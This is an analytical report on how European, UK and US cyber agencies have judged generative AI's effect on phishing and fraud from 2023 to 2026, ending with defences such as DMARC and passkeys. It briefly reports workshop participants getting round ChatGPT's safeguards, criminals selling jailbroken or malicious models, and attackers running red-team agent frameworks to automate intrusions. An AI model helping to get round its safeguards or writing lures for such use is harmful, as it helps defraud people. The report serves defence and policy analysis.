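# Government cyber agencies' assessments of generative AI's effect on phishing

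## Phishing, generative AI and Europol's 2023 report on ChatGPT

Phishing means sending people deceptive messages to get them to reveal passwords, pay money or install malicious software. It is a form of social engineering, the manipulation of people into actions or disclosures that help an attacker. Spear-phishing targets a particular person or organisation by email, text, phone call or social media. Generative AI produces new text, images, audio or video. A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind the chatbot ChatGPT, is generative AI that produces text. Within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, police and cyber agencies began to ask how LLMs would affect phishing, since phishing messages are mostly text. Europol, the European Union's law enforcement agency, published its assessment in March 2023. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the FBI and the US Cybersecurity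 and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) have since published theirs.

### How a phishing attack works

In one form of phishing, a criminal obtains a list of email addresses or phone numbers and sends a message that seems to come from a bank. The message gives a reason to act at once and links to a copy of the bank's login page. When a recipient believes the message and enters a password, the page sends it to the criminal, who either empties the account or sells the password.

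Little of this requires technical skill, because criminals can buy what they need. Europol's *Steal, deal and repeat* (2025), an assessment of the trade in stolen data, describes this market. Its products include phishing kits, which are ready-made imitations of real websites. One supplier, LabHost, charged about 250 US dollars a month for kits, hosting and an overview of the customer's campaigns. It had around 10,000 users worldwide, and the police forces that disrupted it in 2024 linked at least 40,000 phishing domains to it. Other phishing messages deliver malicious software instead of a fake login page. An infostealer, for instance, copies passwords and session cookies from the victim's device. Session cookies are small files that keep a user logged in to a website, so an attacker who has them can enter the account without logging in. Specialist brokers then sell the access to buyers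 that include ransomware gangs.

Fraudsters use business email compromise to obtain a payment. According to Europol's *European Union Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2025), they first get into an employee's mailbox and read the official correspondence. Then they write from that account, or from a lookalike, in the company's style, and attach an invoice that matches a real one except for the bank account number. The wording matters a good deal because the recipient knows how the supposed sender writes.

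A phisher needs addresses, a fake site or malware, a means of sending messages, a way to move the proceeds, and text. An LLM supplies the text, which used to be the weak point of mass phishing. Messages were often ungrammatical because the writer had a poor command of the victim's language, and vague because one text had to fit every recipient. An LLM can correct the grammar without knowing anything about the victim. Vagueness is harder to fix, because details like the recipient's actual supplier or last order must come from a source such as a stolen database or a social media profile. Given those details, an LLM can write a different message for each person and draft replies to victims who write back, both of which used to take up a human writer's time.

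An agency's statement about AI and phishing may concern the volume of phishing, the quality of the messages, or the barrier to entry, meaning the skill, language ability, time and money a person needs to carry out an attack. AI may affect one of these without affecting the others. For example, a gang that already sends a million emails a week from rented equipment may use AI to write better German without sending more emails. A chatbot may also help a beginner run a first campaign, even if the messages deceive nobody.

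### Workshops on ChatGPT

Europol published *ChatGPT* (2023) on 27 March, four months after the chatbot's release. Europol's Innovation Lab, which follows new technologies on behalf of European police forces, produced the report. In May, Europol sent it to the national delegations at the Council of the European Union.

The lab held workshops for analysts and specialists in organised crime, cybercrime, counterterrorism and information technology from across the agency. They gave ChatGPT tasks that a criminal or a police officer might give it and observed its behaviour. They chose ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, because it was the best-known and most widely used LLM open to the public. That same March OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released the more capable GPT-4 and described it as less likely to respond to requests for forbidden content. When Europol rechecked the criminal uses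 on GPT-4, all of them still worked, and some of the harmful answers were more advanced. The participants also found that users could get round the model's safeguards.

Europol kept a longer version of the report for law enforcement. The public version is about a dozen pages long and contains no phishing emails written by the model and no count of experts, prompts or attempts, so outsiders cannot use it to judge how good the emails were or how hard it was to get the model to write them.

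Europol wrote that with LLMs, criminals could produce phishing and online fraud "faster, much more authentically, and at significantly increased scale". Many basic scams had been recognisable by their spelling and grammar mistakes, but now a person with only a basic grasp of English could impersonate an organisation or an individual very realistically. The same person could turn the email into an investment offer or a false request from a chief executive, and could have the model reply to messages in context and in a chosen style. Europol called the phishing emails "already worryingly sophisticated", though it thought the model's code, including code for phishing pages, was still basic.

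The workshops could show that ChatGPT writes a fluent phishing email for somebody who could not write one unaided. The claim about basic English follows almost directly from that and is the best-supported claim in the report, but it concerns only the language barrier to entry. Phishing kits lower the technical barrier without any AI.

The word "authentically" is already a stronger claim. Europol's own experts judged the output, and they knew what it was. Nobody sent the emails to unsuspecting recipients, and measuring how often people fall for such messages would take experiments.

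The claim about scale is the weakest, because it assumes that phishers were limited by how much they could write. That can hardly have limited mass campaigns, where the criminal writes the text once and sends it to everybody. Those are limited by the supply of addresses and sending equipment. An LLM could plausibly raise the volume of spear-phishing, where every message is different, or of frauds that take weeks of correspondence, but Europol made the claim about phishing and online fraud in general.

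Workshops of this kind also could not measure how much criminals used ChatGPT. They produced no figures for how many criminals had adopted it, what share of phishing messages came from it, or how many more victims responded. Europol's references do not supply these figures either. Its discussion of phishing emails cited only one outside work, a publication by the security company WithSecure on writing malicious prompts. Europol did state that criminals had quickly used ChatGPT for malicious software, but its example was a blog post in which Check Point, another security company, demonstrated an attack that began with a spear-phishing email. The demonstration is evidence that criminals could do the same, but only weak evidence that they had.

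The report gives no rates or probabilities. Its claims typically use "can" and "may", and readers cannot tell whether "may" means a chance of one in ten or nine in ten. The NCSC's January 2024 assessment, by contrast, tied such words to a numerical scale. Europol acknowledged the limits, calling the work a first exploration and its examples "a glimpse of what is possible". The Innovation Lab's work is foresight, and a demonstration may well be enough to warn police forces about a new tool. But the workshops could not show whether phishing had grown, so the report is not evidence that it had.

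### From possible use to observed use

Europol's later statements come from a different kind of document, the assessment of serious and organised crime that it publishes every four years. The assessment draws on intelligence from thousands of investigations, so Europol could report what criminals actually do. In the 2025 edition, Europol wrote that generative AI had "drastically reduced the barriers to entry" for digital crime. It said criminals could now write messages in multiple languages, which extends the 2023 point about basic English to the rest of Europe. It also listed the automation of phishing campaigns among the ways AI lets criminals reach more victims with fewer resources.

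This assessment mixes reports of what criminals do with claims about what they could do, sometimes in the same sentence. On business email compromise, Europol wrote that LLMs can easily generate convincing fraud emails, and that criminals now use deepfakes, AI imitations of a person's voice or appearance, to pose as chief executives. Only the claim about deepfakes describes actual use. Elsewhere in its treatment of fraud, Europol stated without qualification that criminals craft their stories with the help of AI, and that automation and AI had driven online fraud to an unprecedented scale, but it did not quantify how much either contributed. The only fraud case it recounts there is JuicyFields, a cannabis investment scheme with reported losses of around 645 million euros, whose operators locked out investors in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's public release.

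In *Steal, deal and repeat*, from the same year, Europol made the firmer claim that wider adoption of LLMs and other generative AI had made many social engineering techniques more effective. Its evidence for this came from outside the agency. Europol cited the security company Trend Micro for the point that generated phishing texts can reflect the language and cultural nuances of the victim's location. For the effect on victims, it relied on one academic study, reporting click rates of about 12% for messages drafted by humans and about 54% for messages from LLMs. Europol's own intelligence work supports a narrower claim, that criminal platforms sell subscriptions to malicious LLMs alongside phishing kits. This shows that there is a market, and presumably some demand, but not how well the products work. Europol added that it could describe only the parts of the trade visible to its cybercrime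 centre.

The newest edition of Europol's cybercrime assessment, *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), covers developments in 2025. Riehle (2026), in *IOCTA 2026*, gives its publication date as 28 April 2026. In this edition, Europol does report observed use of generative AI. It wrote that the technology has improved fraudsters' ability to personalise social engineering, and that during 2025 it enabled networks outside the EU to target people inside it at high speed and on a vast scale. Europol reports that criminals use AI to impersonate bank helpdesks and police officers, to make business email compromise more realistic and to write conversation scripts for fraud call centre staff. They also deploy voice chatbots that screen victims before a human operator takes over.

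Europol still has no measure of how much phishing involves generative AI. It describes its data as primarily qualitative, and the core of the data comes from major investigations that it supported in 2025. Investigators who seize a gang's computers can establish that the gang used an LLM, but they cannot infer the share of all phishing that involves one, because major cases are not a representative sample and it is seldom possible to tell whether an LLM wrote a well-written email. In 2023 Europol noted that the known tools for detecting AI-written text had very low accuracy. The claim that fraudsters use generative AI deserves much more confidence in 2026 than it did in 2023, but the size of the effect is as uncertain as it was then.

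The volume of phishing depends on sending equipment as well as text, and Europol's 2026 assessment describes that equipment in some detail. A SIM box holds hundreds of phone SIM cards, and a group of these boxes, called a SIM farm, can send text messages and make calls by the thousand. In October 2025 police arrested seven Latvians who had rented out a SIM farm to other criminals. It had at least 1,200 SIM boxes with 40,000 SIM cards, and customers had used it to create more than 49 million online accounts. Most of the fraud schemes that ran on it involved phishing for access to email and bank accounts. Europol's account of the case does not mention AI. Europol wrote that SIM farms now underpin most online fraud operations, and that the networks behind them can rebuild for as long as they can buy and register SIM cards in bulk.

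Europol also gave an explanation for the prominence of phishing that does not involve LLMs, calling phishing by email and text message a direct adaptation to two-factor authentication, the requirement in EU rules that customers prove their identity in a second way besides the password. If that is right, phishing might have become more prominent in these years even without ChatGPT, and a rise in phishing reports would not by itself be evidence of AI use.

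Forecasts in the 2026 edition shift to agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out a series of steps on their own. Europol expects criminals to use such systems to automate parts of the fraud process, raising the threat to "unprecedented levels". It is unclear how far this has already happened. In the chapter on fraud, Europol called the deployment of agentic AI "a developing driver for crime", while in its outlook it wrote that cybercriminals had already begun using systems that can run entire criminal workflows with little or no human involvement. Both statements could be true if such use was still rare, but the outlook gives no examples to show whether it was.

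## The UK NCSC's assessments from January 2024 to November 2026

The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. Its analysts combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources to judge what attackers are doing and what they will probably do next. When the NCSC released its May 2025 assessment, the cabinet minister Pat McFadden said the government was declassifying an intelligence assessment, Tech Monitor reported. The NCSC's 2024 and 2025 assessments show how sure the analysts are, but they contain no cases, no figures on phishing and no references for individual judgements, so outsiders have to take the evidence on trust. Europol at least described the workshops behind its 2023 report on ChatGPT.

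### The probability yardstick

The analysts express likelihood in terms from the probability yardstick, a scale that the whole UK intelligence community uses. It comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the government body that sets standards for such work.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
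| Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

The gaps between the ranges keep neighbouring phrases distinct. "Realistic possibility" is the easiest phrase to misread, since an ordinary reader might take it to mean a one-in-ten chance.

The main judgement of the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published on 24 January 2024, was that AI would "almost certainly" make cyber attacks more numerous and more harmful over the next two years. On the report's probability yardstick, "almost certainly" means a probability of 95% or more. That probability applies to any increase, however large, so the forecast would be correct whether AI added 1% to the number of attacks or doubled it. The forecast also covers all cyber attacks, not only phishing.

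The NCSC's closest judgement on phishing itself is that AI helps attackers with reconnaissance (researching a target) and social engineering, "almost certainly" making both more effective, more efficient and harder to detect. This is a firm claim about the quality of phishing, but the NCSC again doesn't estimate the size of the effect. The yardstick also doesn't measure the quality of the evidence. Analysts can be 95% sure because of intercepted messages or because of a plausible argument, and the public text doesn't show which it was.

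### Why the least skilled gain most

The NCSC uses "uplift" to mean the extra capability that AI gives an attacker. It graded uplift in four steps, from lowest to highest: minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift. "Uplift" on its own is therefore a higher grade than "moderate uplift". The NCSC estimated the uplift over two years for three groups of attackers at each stage of an attack.

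| Group of attackers | Reconnaissance | Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Tools (malware, exploits) | Lateral movement (spreading through a network) | Exfiltration (copying data out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable states | Moderate uplift | Uplift | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Uplift |
| Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Moderate uplift | Uplift | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | Uplift |
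| Novice criminals, less-skilled hackers-for-hire, hacktivists | Uplift | Significant uplift (from low base) | Moderate uplift (from low base) | No uplift | Uplift |

Only phishing by novices gets the top grade in the table. This follows from the definition of uplift, which is the improvement over what an actor could do without AI. An intelligence service already employs people who write the target's language and have time to study the target, so an LLM mostly saves it labour. A novice has no such staff. If a professional team fools 20 recipients in 100 without AI and 24 with it, while a novice goes from 1 to 8, the novice has gained more but is still much weaker, which is what "from low base" means.

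The other part of the explanation is that some uses of AI require more than others. The NCSC wrote that an attacker would have to train a model on good exploit data to generate malware that evades current filters, and that perhaps only highly capable states have enough of this data. Spear-phishing, which the analysts class as a low-sophistication operation, requires no such training because publicly available models are already good enough. They judged it almost certain that less-skilled attackers would gain significantly in this kind of operation by 2025, and that capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay. Europol later reported a market for such tools.

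The grades are less precise than the table suggests. In the table, the middle group gets "uplift" for social engineering. In the text, the analysts wrote that most of the states and companies in that group would gain "moderate" uplift over the next eighteen months, and that established criminal groups would likely gain "some". The shorter period may explain the difference, or the analysts may have used the words loosely. Either way, it would be unwise to rely much on the difference between two neighbouring grades. The ranking of novices above the rest is more reliable because it appears in both the text and the table.

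The NCSC also identified data as the main constraint on automating the reconnaissance and social engineering used in large-scale phishing, since attackers still need facts about each recipient. It expected this constraint to loosen because attackers can feed stolen data to AI to target their next attacks better. It called that improvement almost certain, though mainly from 2025 onwards.

### From better lures to ransomware

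The NCSC cared about phishing largely because it can give ransomware gangs access to an organisation's network, which they need before they can encrypt or steal data and demand payment. The NCSC argued in a series of steps that better phishing lures would lead to more ransomware, but it gave probabilities for only some of the steps.

The NCSC stated as fact that generative AI could already hold a convincing exchange with a victim and produce lure documents without the translation, spelling and grammar mistakes that often reveal phishing. It judged that this would "highly likely" (80–90%) increase over the following two years as models improved and more people used them. Attackers, including ransomware gangs, were already using AI for phishing, and the NCSC judged that this would "almost certainly" (95% or more) continue. It also stated, without a probability phrase, that phishing plays an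 important part in giving criminals their first access to a network. It therefore concluded that criminals' use of AI to improve access would "likely" (55–75%) contribute to the global ransomware threat.

So the conclusion is less certain than the two forecasts it rests on, as it should be, and even a little less certain than they require. At the bottom of their ranges, the forecasts have a 20% and a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that both are right is at least 75%, the very top of the range for "likely". The remaining doubt is presumably about the step from access to ransomware, which the NCSC did not discuss. That doubt is reasonable, because a gang that already has more stolen logins than it can use gains little from another batch, and access to a network is worth less when the victim has working backups. "Contribute to" is also a weak claim, since a handful of extra attacks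 would satisfy it.

The NCSC's boldest statement about phishing in the assessment is that, up to 2025, generative AI and LLMs "will make it difficult for everyone" to judge whether an email or a password reset request is genuine, whatever their understanding of cyber security. The NCSC states that it uses the yardstick for every judgement and prediction, so this sentence should include a probability phrase from the scale, but it has none. The NCSC also cites no experiment in which experts and lay people tried to tell real messages from fake ones. The claim is plausible for password resets, which are short, standard texts that criminals could always copy from the real company. For longer messages, it amounts to saying that fluent language removes the clue people relied on most. Other clues remain, such as the sender's address and the nature of the request, and experts presumably use these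 better than beginners do. Judging messages may become difficult for everyone, but nothing in the assessment implies that it will be equally difficult for everyone.

### Two limits of the 2024 forecast

The NCSC assumed that there would be no significant breakthrough in transformative AI during the two years, meaning an advanced system with a transformative effect on society, such as one that learns to surpass people at most intellectual tasks. The analysts wanted to keep this assumption under review because they were concerned about malware and the discovery of unknown software flaws. The phishing forecast depends on it much less, because the models of January 2024 could already write a good lure and the forecast assumed only wider use and some ordinary improvement.

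The other limit matters more for phishing. AI also helps defenders, for instance by identifying malicious emails, and the NCSC wrote that this would offset the effect of AI on the threat. It did not estimate by how much, and said more work was needed to find out. A filter that catches machine-written phishing reduces the number of messages people read but not the number sent, so attacks could increase as forecast while the number of victims stayed the same.

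The analysts wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of cyber operations "will indicate" that attackers had managed to harness AI. Such increases would fit the forecast, but they could also have other causes, such as the SIM farms that Europol described.

In the press release for its 2024 Annual Review, the NCSC described AI's effect on attacks in the present tense instead of the future. It wrote that cyber criminals use AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks, and referred back to the January assessment, but gave no figure.

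### The move to software flaws in May 2025

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on 7 May 2025, does not use the word "phishing" and mentions social engineering only once, in a list. The NCSC judged that attackers were "almost certainly already using AI" to enhance their existing methods, and named reconnaissance, research into software flaws, access through social engineering, basic malware and the processing of stolen data.

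The NCSC wrote that the most significant development would "highly likely" come from AI that helps attackers find and exploit flaws in software. Once a software company announces a flaw and publishes a fix, attackers race to use the flaw against organisations that have not installed the fix. The time between announcement and attack had already shrunk to days, and the NCSC thought it almost certain that AI would shorten it further. Such attacks can succeed without tricking anyone into opening an email or typing a password into a fake page.

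In the 2024 assessment, novices' largest gain was in phishing. In 2025, the NCSC expected skilled criminals to get round the safeguards on commercial AI models and sell the result as a service. This would improve novices' abilities, "from a low base", in opportunistic information gathering and disruptive operations. The analysts judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" by 2027, meaning a 25–35% chance.

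The NCSC presented the new assessment as building on the old one, confined it to the most significant effects, and withdrew nothing, so the text does not show that the agency had come to think less of the phishing threat. A more likely explanation for the change in emphasis is that most of AI's effect on phishing had already happened. Fluent text in any language had been easy to produce since 2023, so a forecast made in 2025 had little to add, whereas AI's ability to find flaws was still growing. Attackers also divide their time between phishing and exploiting flaws. If flaws become easier to exploit, phishing could account for a smaller share of break-ins even while the number of phishing messages rises.

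The 2025 assessment addresses the question about defence that the NCSC left open in 2024. The NCSC saw only a "remote chance", at most 5%, that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. It expected a divide between systems that keep pace with attackers and a large proportion that do not. If the same holds for email filters, which the assessment does not discuss, the people who receive the most convincing phishing may often have the weakest protection against it.

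### The judgements of November 2026

The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, from November 2026, extends the series to 2028. Like the 2025 assessment, it is about intrusion into computer systems and draws on classified, industry, academic and open sources.

In its Annual Review of 3 November 2026, the NCSC judged that AI would "highly likely" increase the efficiency and scale of hostile actors' work, including ransomware attacks, the exploitation of vulnerabilities and social engineering, according to Telecompaper's *NCSC highlights growing threat of AI-enabled cyber attacks*. The technology blog The IT Nerd (2026), summarising the review in *UK warns AI-powered ransomware will likely target critical infrastructure by 2028*, reports that AI is already accelerating reconnaissance, social engineering and the discovery of flaws.

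"Highly likely" is one step below the "almost certainly" of January 2024. The 2024 judgement was about how effective and detectable social engineering is, while the 2026 one is about the scale and efficiency of many activities together, so the lower term need not mean that the NCSC has weakened its earlier judgement. There is also some reason not to apply the yardstick to every sentence of the review. In the summary line of the review's chapter on AI, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC called it "unlikely" that AI would fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors. Taken literally, this means about a one in three chance of such a change, which is surely more than the NCSC meant.

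The review focuses on software flaws. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports the speech in which the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, launched it. Horne attributed the danger to vulnerabilities that organisations had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now find and exploit on a huge scale. As evidence, he pointed to suppliers that now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, although Martin added that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. In Horne's view, AI had not invented new ways to attack. His 2026 lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, had the same focus. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC expects that by 2028 attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology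 across critical infrastructure.

However, Constantin (2026) reports in *NCSC annual review* that the NCSC still lists phishing among the four starting points that account for most incidents at large organisations. Joshua Marpet, a consultant at the security company Finite State, told The IT Nerd that an attacker could spend 10,000 dollars on an exploit for an unknown flaw, or spend 20 minutes on an email that plays on pity or urgency, which a small free model can help to write. His figures are off the cuff and come from an industry that sells protection, but his reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because attackers don't need an expensive way in while a cheap one works. The argument weakens as AI makes flaws cheaper to find, as the NCSC was forecasting it would.

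### The late 2026 posts on AI agents

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC published a blog post about attacks that criminals run with AI agents. Martin (2026) describes the post in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents. The attackers use frameworks that security professionals built for red teaming, which means testing a client's systems by attacking them with permission. The most prominent framework is Artex. Attackers combine such a framework with a cheap open model or with a commercial model accessed through an illegal reseller.

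Martin's account of the post does not mention phishing. The weaknesses it mentions are technical, such as a forgotten access key or an unprotected API, an interface through which programs exchange data. An agent has advantages over a person in finding these because it works faster, searches exhaustively, learns from each failure at once and costs little to run. It is also noisy, so defenders can detect it easily, at least for now. The NCSC wrote both that the tools give attackers no new capability and that they contribute to "an uplift in capability". The two statements are compatible if the uplift lies in speed, persistence and cost. In 2024 the agency had similarly described the uplift in phishing as a gain in effectiveness and efficiency for a familiar method.

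The rise the NCSC reported in November is therefore not evidence of a rise in phishing. The two could still be connected, because an agent that finds an exposed customer database gives its operator the kind of data whose availability, according to the 2024 assessment, limits automated social engineering. Martin's account includes no such case.

In early December, Peter Haigh of the NCSC followed with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Its title and summary line are about the progress of frontier models (the most advanced AI systems) and the risk this creates for all organisations, and neither refers to phishing.

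## Warnings and guidance from the FBI and CISA

The FBI and CISA usually write about phishing to tell people what to do about it. The FBI investigates cybercrime and publishes public service announcements through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where victims report fraud. CISA helps federal agencies, local governments and companies protect their systems, and writes guidance for them. These documents differ from intelligence assessments such as the NCSC's, which tie judgements to numerical probabilities. The FBI describes what criminals do and recommends precautions, mostly without giving a probability, a case or a reference.

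An FBI warning that criminals write messages with AI shows that the bureau takes the practice seriously, but its flat wording is not evidence of how common the practice is. The statement is true whether ten gangs do so or ten thousand, and the warning makes sense either way because most of the precautions are easy to take.

### CISA's advice with and without AI

CISA, the NSA, the FBI and MS-ISAC published *Phishing Guidance* in October 2023, seven months after Europol's report on ChatGPT. The guide does not mention AI. (The NSA is the US signals intelligence agency, and MS-ISAC shares information on cyber threats among state and local governments.) It covers phishing for passwords and phishing that delivers malware. Attackers pose as supervisors, colleagues or IT staff by email, text message or workplace chat, and fake the caller ID when they phone. Free tools such as GoPhish and Zphisher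 help them send individual targets "specific and convincing lures". The agencies therefore already considered convincing spear-phishing a common problem before they linked it to AI.

The agencies may have left AI out because they had too little evidence of its use, or because it would not have changed their advice. The second explanation fits the guide well, because most of the guide covers login methods, mail server settings and ways to block malware, and these work the same however well the attacker writes.

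Three months later, CISA (2024) did address AI in *Risk in Focus*, a fact sheet for election officials dated 18 January 2024. Its main judgement was that generative AI would "likely not introduce new risks" in that year's elections but might amplify existing ones. CISA did not define "likely" numerically. It wrote that AI tools could enable better spear-phishing of election officials and their staff. It also wrote that malicious use of AI in general makes familiar tactics faster, more sophisticated and much cheaper, and can increase the scale of cyber incidents. It did not estimate the size of any of these effects.

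In its footnotes, CISA cited one news article, from the website BleepingComputer, for the claim that cybercriminals use AI chatbots in sophisticated phishing campaigns. For two claims about state actors, it cited an article by the security company Mandiant, which said in the title that attackers are interested in generative AI but that "Use Remains Limited". CISA did not misreport anything, since Mandiant did report some use, but an election official who skipped the footnotes would hardly have guessed that one of the sources described that use as limited.

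An official at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, also gave a restrained assessment. Kahangama said in April that phishing emails polished by AI "may be a little bit more believable", according to Government Executive's *AI is creating ‘more sophisticated’ but not unprecedented election threats* (2024). Europol had called such emails "already worryingly sophisticated" a year earlier.

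### The FBI's warnings of 2024

The FBI's San Francisco office issued its warning on 8 May 2024, according to RWC Pulse. Piedmont Exedra's *FBI warns against the ‘escalating threat’ of cyber criminals using AI* reports that the office described phishing messages that attackers tailor to specific recipients and write with proper grammar and spelling, which makes the deception more likely to succeed. The office also warned that criminals clone the voice or video image of someone the victim trusts to obtain sensitive information or get a payment approved. i-HLS's *The FBI Releases Warning of AI Voice Cloning Scams* quotes the FBI's description of AI as an addition to "schemes that attackers already use" that increases their speed, scale and automation.

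The San Francisco office made claims about both quality and volume. Its claim about grammar is safe to accept, but its claim about tailoring is less certain because the office does not explain, in the quoted passages, where attackers get the facts about each recipient. It also did not estimate how much more often people fall for the messages.

The FBI went into much more detail in a public service announcement of 3 December 2024, *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud*. It opens by claiming that generative AI lets criminals commit fraud at greater scale, and that this "increases the believability of their schemes". Scale does not make a scheme believable, and the FBI separates the two effects in the next sentences, where it says that AI saves criminals time and effort and corrects the human errors that might have warned the victim.

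Most of the examples of AI-generated text relate directly to phishing. Criminals use AI to write messages faster and so reach more people. Foreign criminals use it to translate their messages to Americans without the usual mistakes. Criminals also use it to create fake social media profiles in bulk and write text for fraudulent investment websites. On these websites, they embed chatbots that prompt visitors to click on malicious links.

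The other examples mostly concern what happens after the first message, when the victim wants proof. Criminals generate photos to send privately to victims who doubt the sender is real, and they forge driver's licences and the credentials of police officers or bank staff. They use short clips of a relative's cloned voice to ask for emergency money or demand a ransom. They also use cloned voices to get into bank accounts, and generated video to pose as company executives or police officers in live calls. If the FBI is right, people can no longer verify a sender by asking for a photo or a video call.

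It is hard to tell how many of these uses the FBI had seen. The bureau introduced the list as examples of how criminals "may use" generative AI, but wrote nearly every item in the present tense, as something criminals do. Some items presumably come from investigations and others from prediction, but the FBI did not say which in the announcement.

Both warnings describe people who already commit fraud and now do it faster or better, and neither mentions novices. The point about translation does concern a barrier to entry, since it lets criminals with poor English target Americans, but they are still existing criminals. In April, Cynthia Kaiser, deputy assistant director of the FBI's cyber division, told a conference that AI makes email fraud more convincing and attacks less laborious, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Accelerating Cybercriminal Activity and Defenses, FBI Says* (2024). She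 did speak about beginners in June, when The Washington Times (2024) quoted her as saying that with AI "a beginner hacker can go to the intermediate level", while the most sophisticated adversaries become more efficient. This resembles the NCSC's view that the least skilled gain most. But Kaiser was describing hackers in general, her example was code that evades malware detection, and she called the adversaries "at least mildly better". Her remarks are therefore weak evidence that AI has turned novices into competent phishers.

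### Notices from 2025 and 2026

Since then the FBI has mostly mentioned AI in notices about particular schemes. *FBI Warns of Fake Video Scams* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a December 2025 notice about criminals who text a victim, falsely claim to have kidnapped a relative and send what looks like a genuine photo or video. In July 2026 the FBI updated a warning about scammers who pose as staff of its complaint center and approach people who have already lost money to fraud. They use AI-generated videos to promote the scheme and fake websites to collect personal details. The Washington Examiner's *FBI warns AI playing growing role in romance scams* reports that the FBI's San Francisco office issued a similar warning about romance scams before Valentine's Day.

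The FBI issued two notices about the midterm elections in October 2026, the second jointly with CISA. In the first, *Scammers Exploit 2026 U.S. Midterm Election to Perpetrate Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2026), the FBI wrote that scammers use AI to generate realistic voices, images and written messages in the name of candidates, government bodies and trusted contacts, and that this realism makes the schemes harder to detect. In one scheme, an ordinary phishing text or email tells people that they are not registered to vote and links to a fake state registration page. The FBI did not say how often this scheme involves AI. In the joint alert of 16 October, the agencies warned that attackers may use AI to make fraudulent emails and texts more realistic, according to EconoTimes' *FBI, CISA Warn of AI Cyber Threats Ahead of US Midterms* (2026). CISA's position had therefore changed little since January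 2024, as it still described AI as improving the messages used in a known threat.

The joint alert calls AI "super intelligence". Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that a Trump administration executive order requires the term. The term does not mean that attackers have systems beyond human ability.

The same term appears in the title of the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December. The announcement describes campaigns since at least October in which attackers used Artex and similar frameworks to automate break-ins, from the first scan of a target to the theft of data. It is not about phishing, since the attackers guessed passwords and did not have to deceive anyone. In password spraying, for instance, a program tries a few common passwords on many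 accounts.

This announcement gives much better evidence than the notices about phishing. The FBI drew on its own investigations and on reports from victims, and published a long list of internet addresses the attackers had used, which companies can search for in their own records. Automated break-ins leave traces such as these addresses and bursts of requests faster than any person could send, but a well-written email carries no comparable trace of the LLM that wrote it. The lack of similar evidence for AI phishing therefore does not suggest that it is rare.

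The allied agencies' latest joint statement also does not discuss phishing. The heads of the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US), including CISA, the NSA and the NCSC, signed *The AI shift in cyber risk* on 22 June 2026. It says that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors" and makes attacks faster and more complex. It does not specify which barriers, and the only mechanism it describes is that attackers exploit software flaws sooner after discovery. Like the NCSC's assessment of May 2025, it is mainly about software flaws. Of its five practical actions, only the one on identity and access, which includes strong authentication, is directly relevant to phishing.

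### Which defences survive better-written messages

Some of the measures these agencies recommend work only if a person notices that a message is fake, while others work even when it fools everyone who reads it. Suppose a clerk in accounts receives an email that seems to come from a manager. It asks the clerk to pay a supplier's invoice into a new bank account before noon, and links to a page where the clerk must log in to see the invoice. A clumsy forger would misspell the supplier's name and get the manager's tone wrong, but an LLM given a few of the manager's old emails can get both right.

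Generative AI undermines much traditional phishing training. CISA, NSA, FBI and MS-ISAC put training first in their list of measures against password theft, and wanted staff to learn to identify suspicious emails. In December 2024 the FBI advised people to look for distorted hands and inaccurate shadows in pictures, and to listen for odd tone and word choice on the phone. The Boston Police Department's *BPD Community Alert*, which relays an FBI warning about fake messages from US officials, still lists "odd spellings or grammar errors" as a red flag. All these clues are production faults that better tools remove. The advice may do harm if people conclude that an email without mistakes must be genuine. Victims may also have no time to look for faults, because criminals in the fake kidnappings that Schneier describes sometimes send the pictures as timed messages.

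Training people to spot suspicious requests still has some value, because even a well-written phishing email has to make its request, such as a payment to a new account. The FBI's San Francisco office told people to beware of urgent messages that ask for money or credentials, Piedmont Exedra reports.

Email authentication does not depend on the clerk. The company publishes a list of the servers that may send its email (a standard called SPF) and adds a digital signature to each message (DKIM). Under a third standard, DMARC, it can also tell other mail systems to reject messages that use its domain but fail these checks. If the forger puts the manager's exact address in the sender line, the mail server refuses the email before the clerk sees it, however well it is written. But the forger's email can pass the checks if it comes from a domain that differs by one letter, or from the manager's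 own account after a break-in.

If the email does arrive and the clerk follows the link, a code sent by text message offers little protection, because the clerk types it into the fake page along with the password and the attacker enters both on the real site. CISA recommended phishing-resistant authentication based on FIDO, the standard that passkeys use. The clerk's device holds a secret key tied to the real site's address and uses it to sign a fresh challenge at each login. The browser will not use that key at any other address, so the fake page collects nothing the attacker can reuse, even if the clerk believes the page is real.

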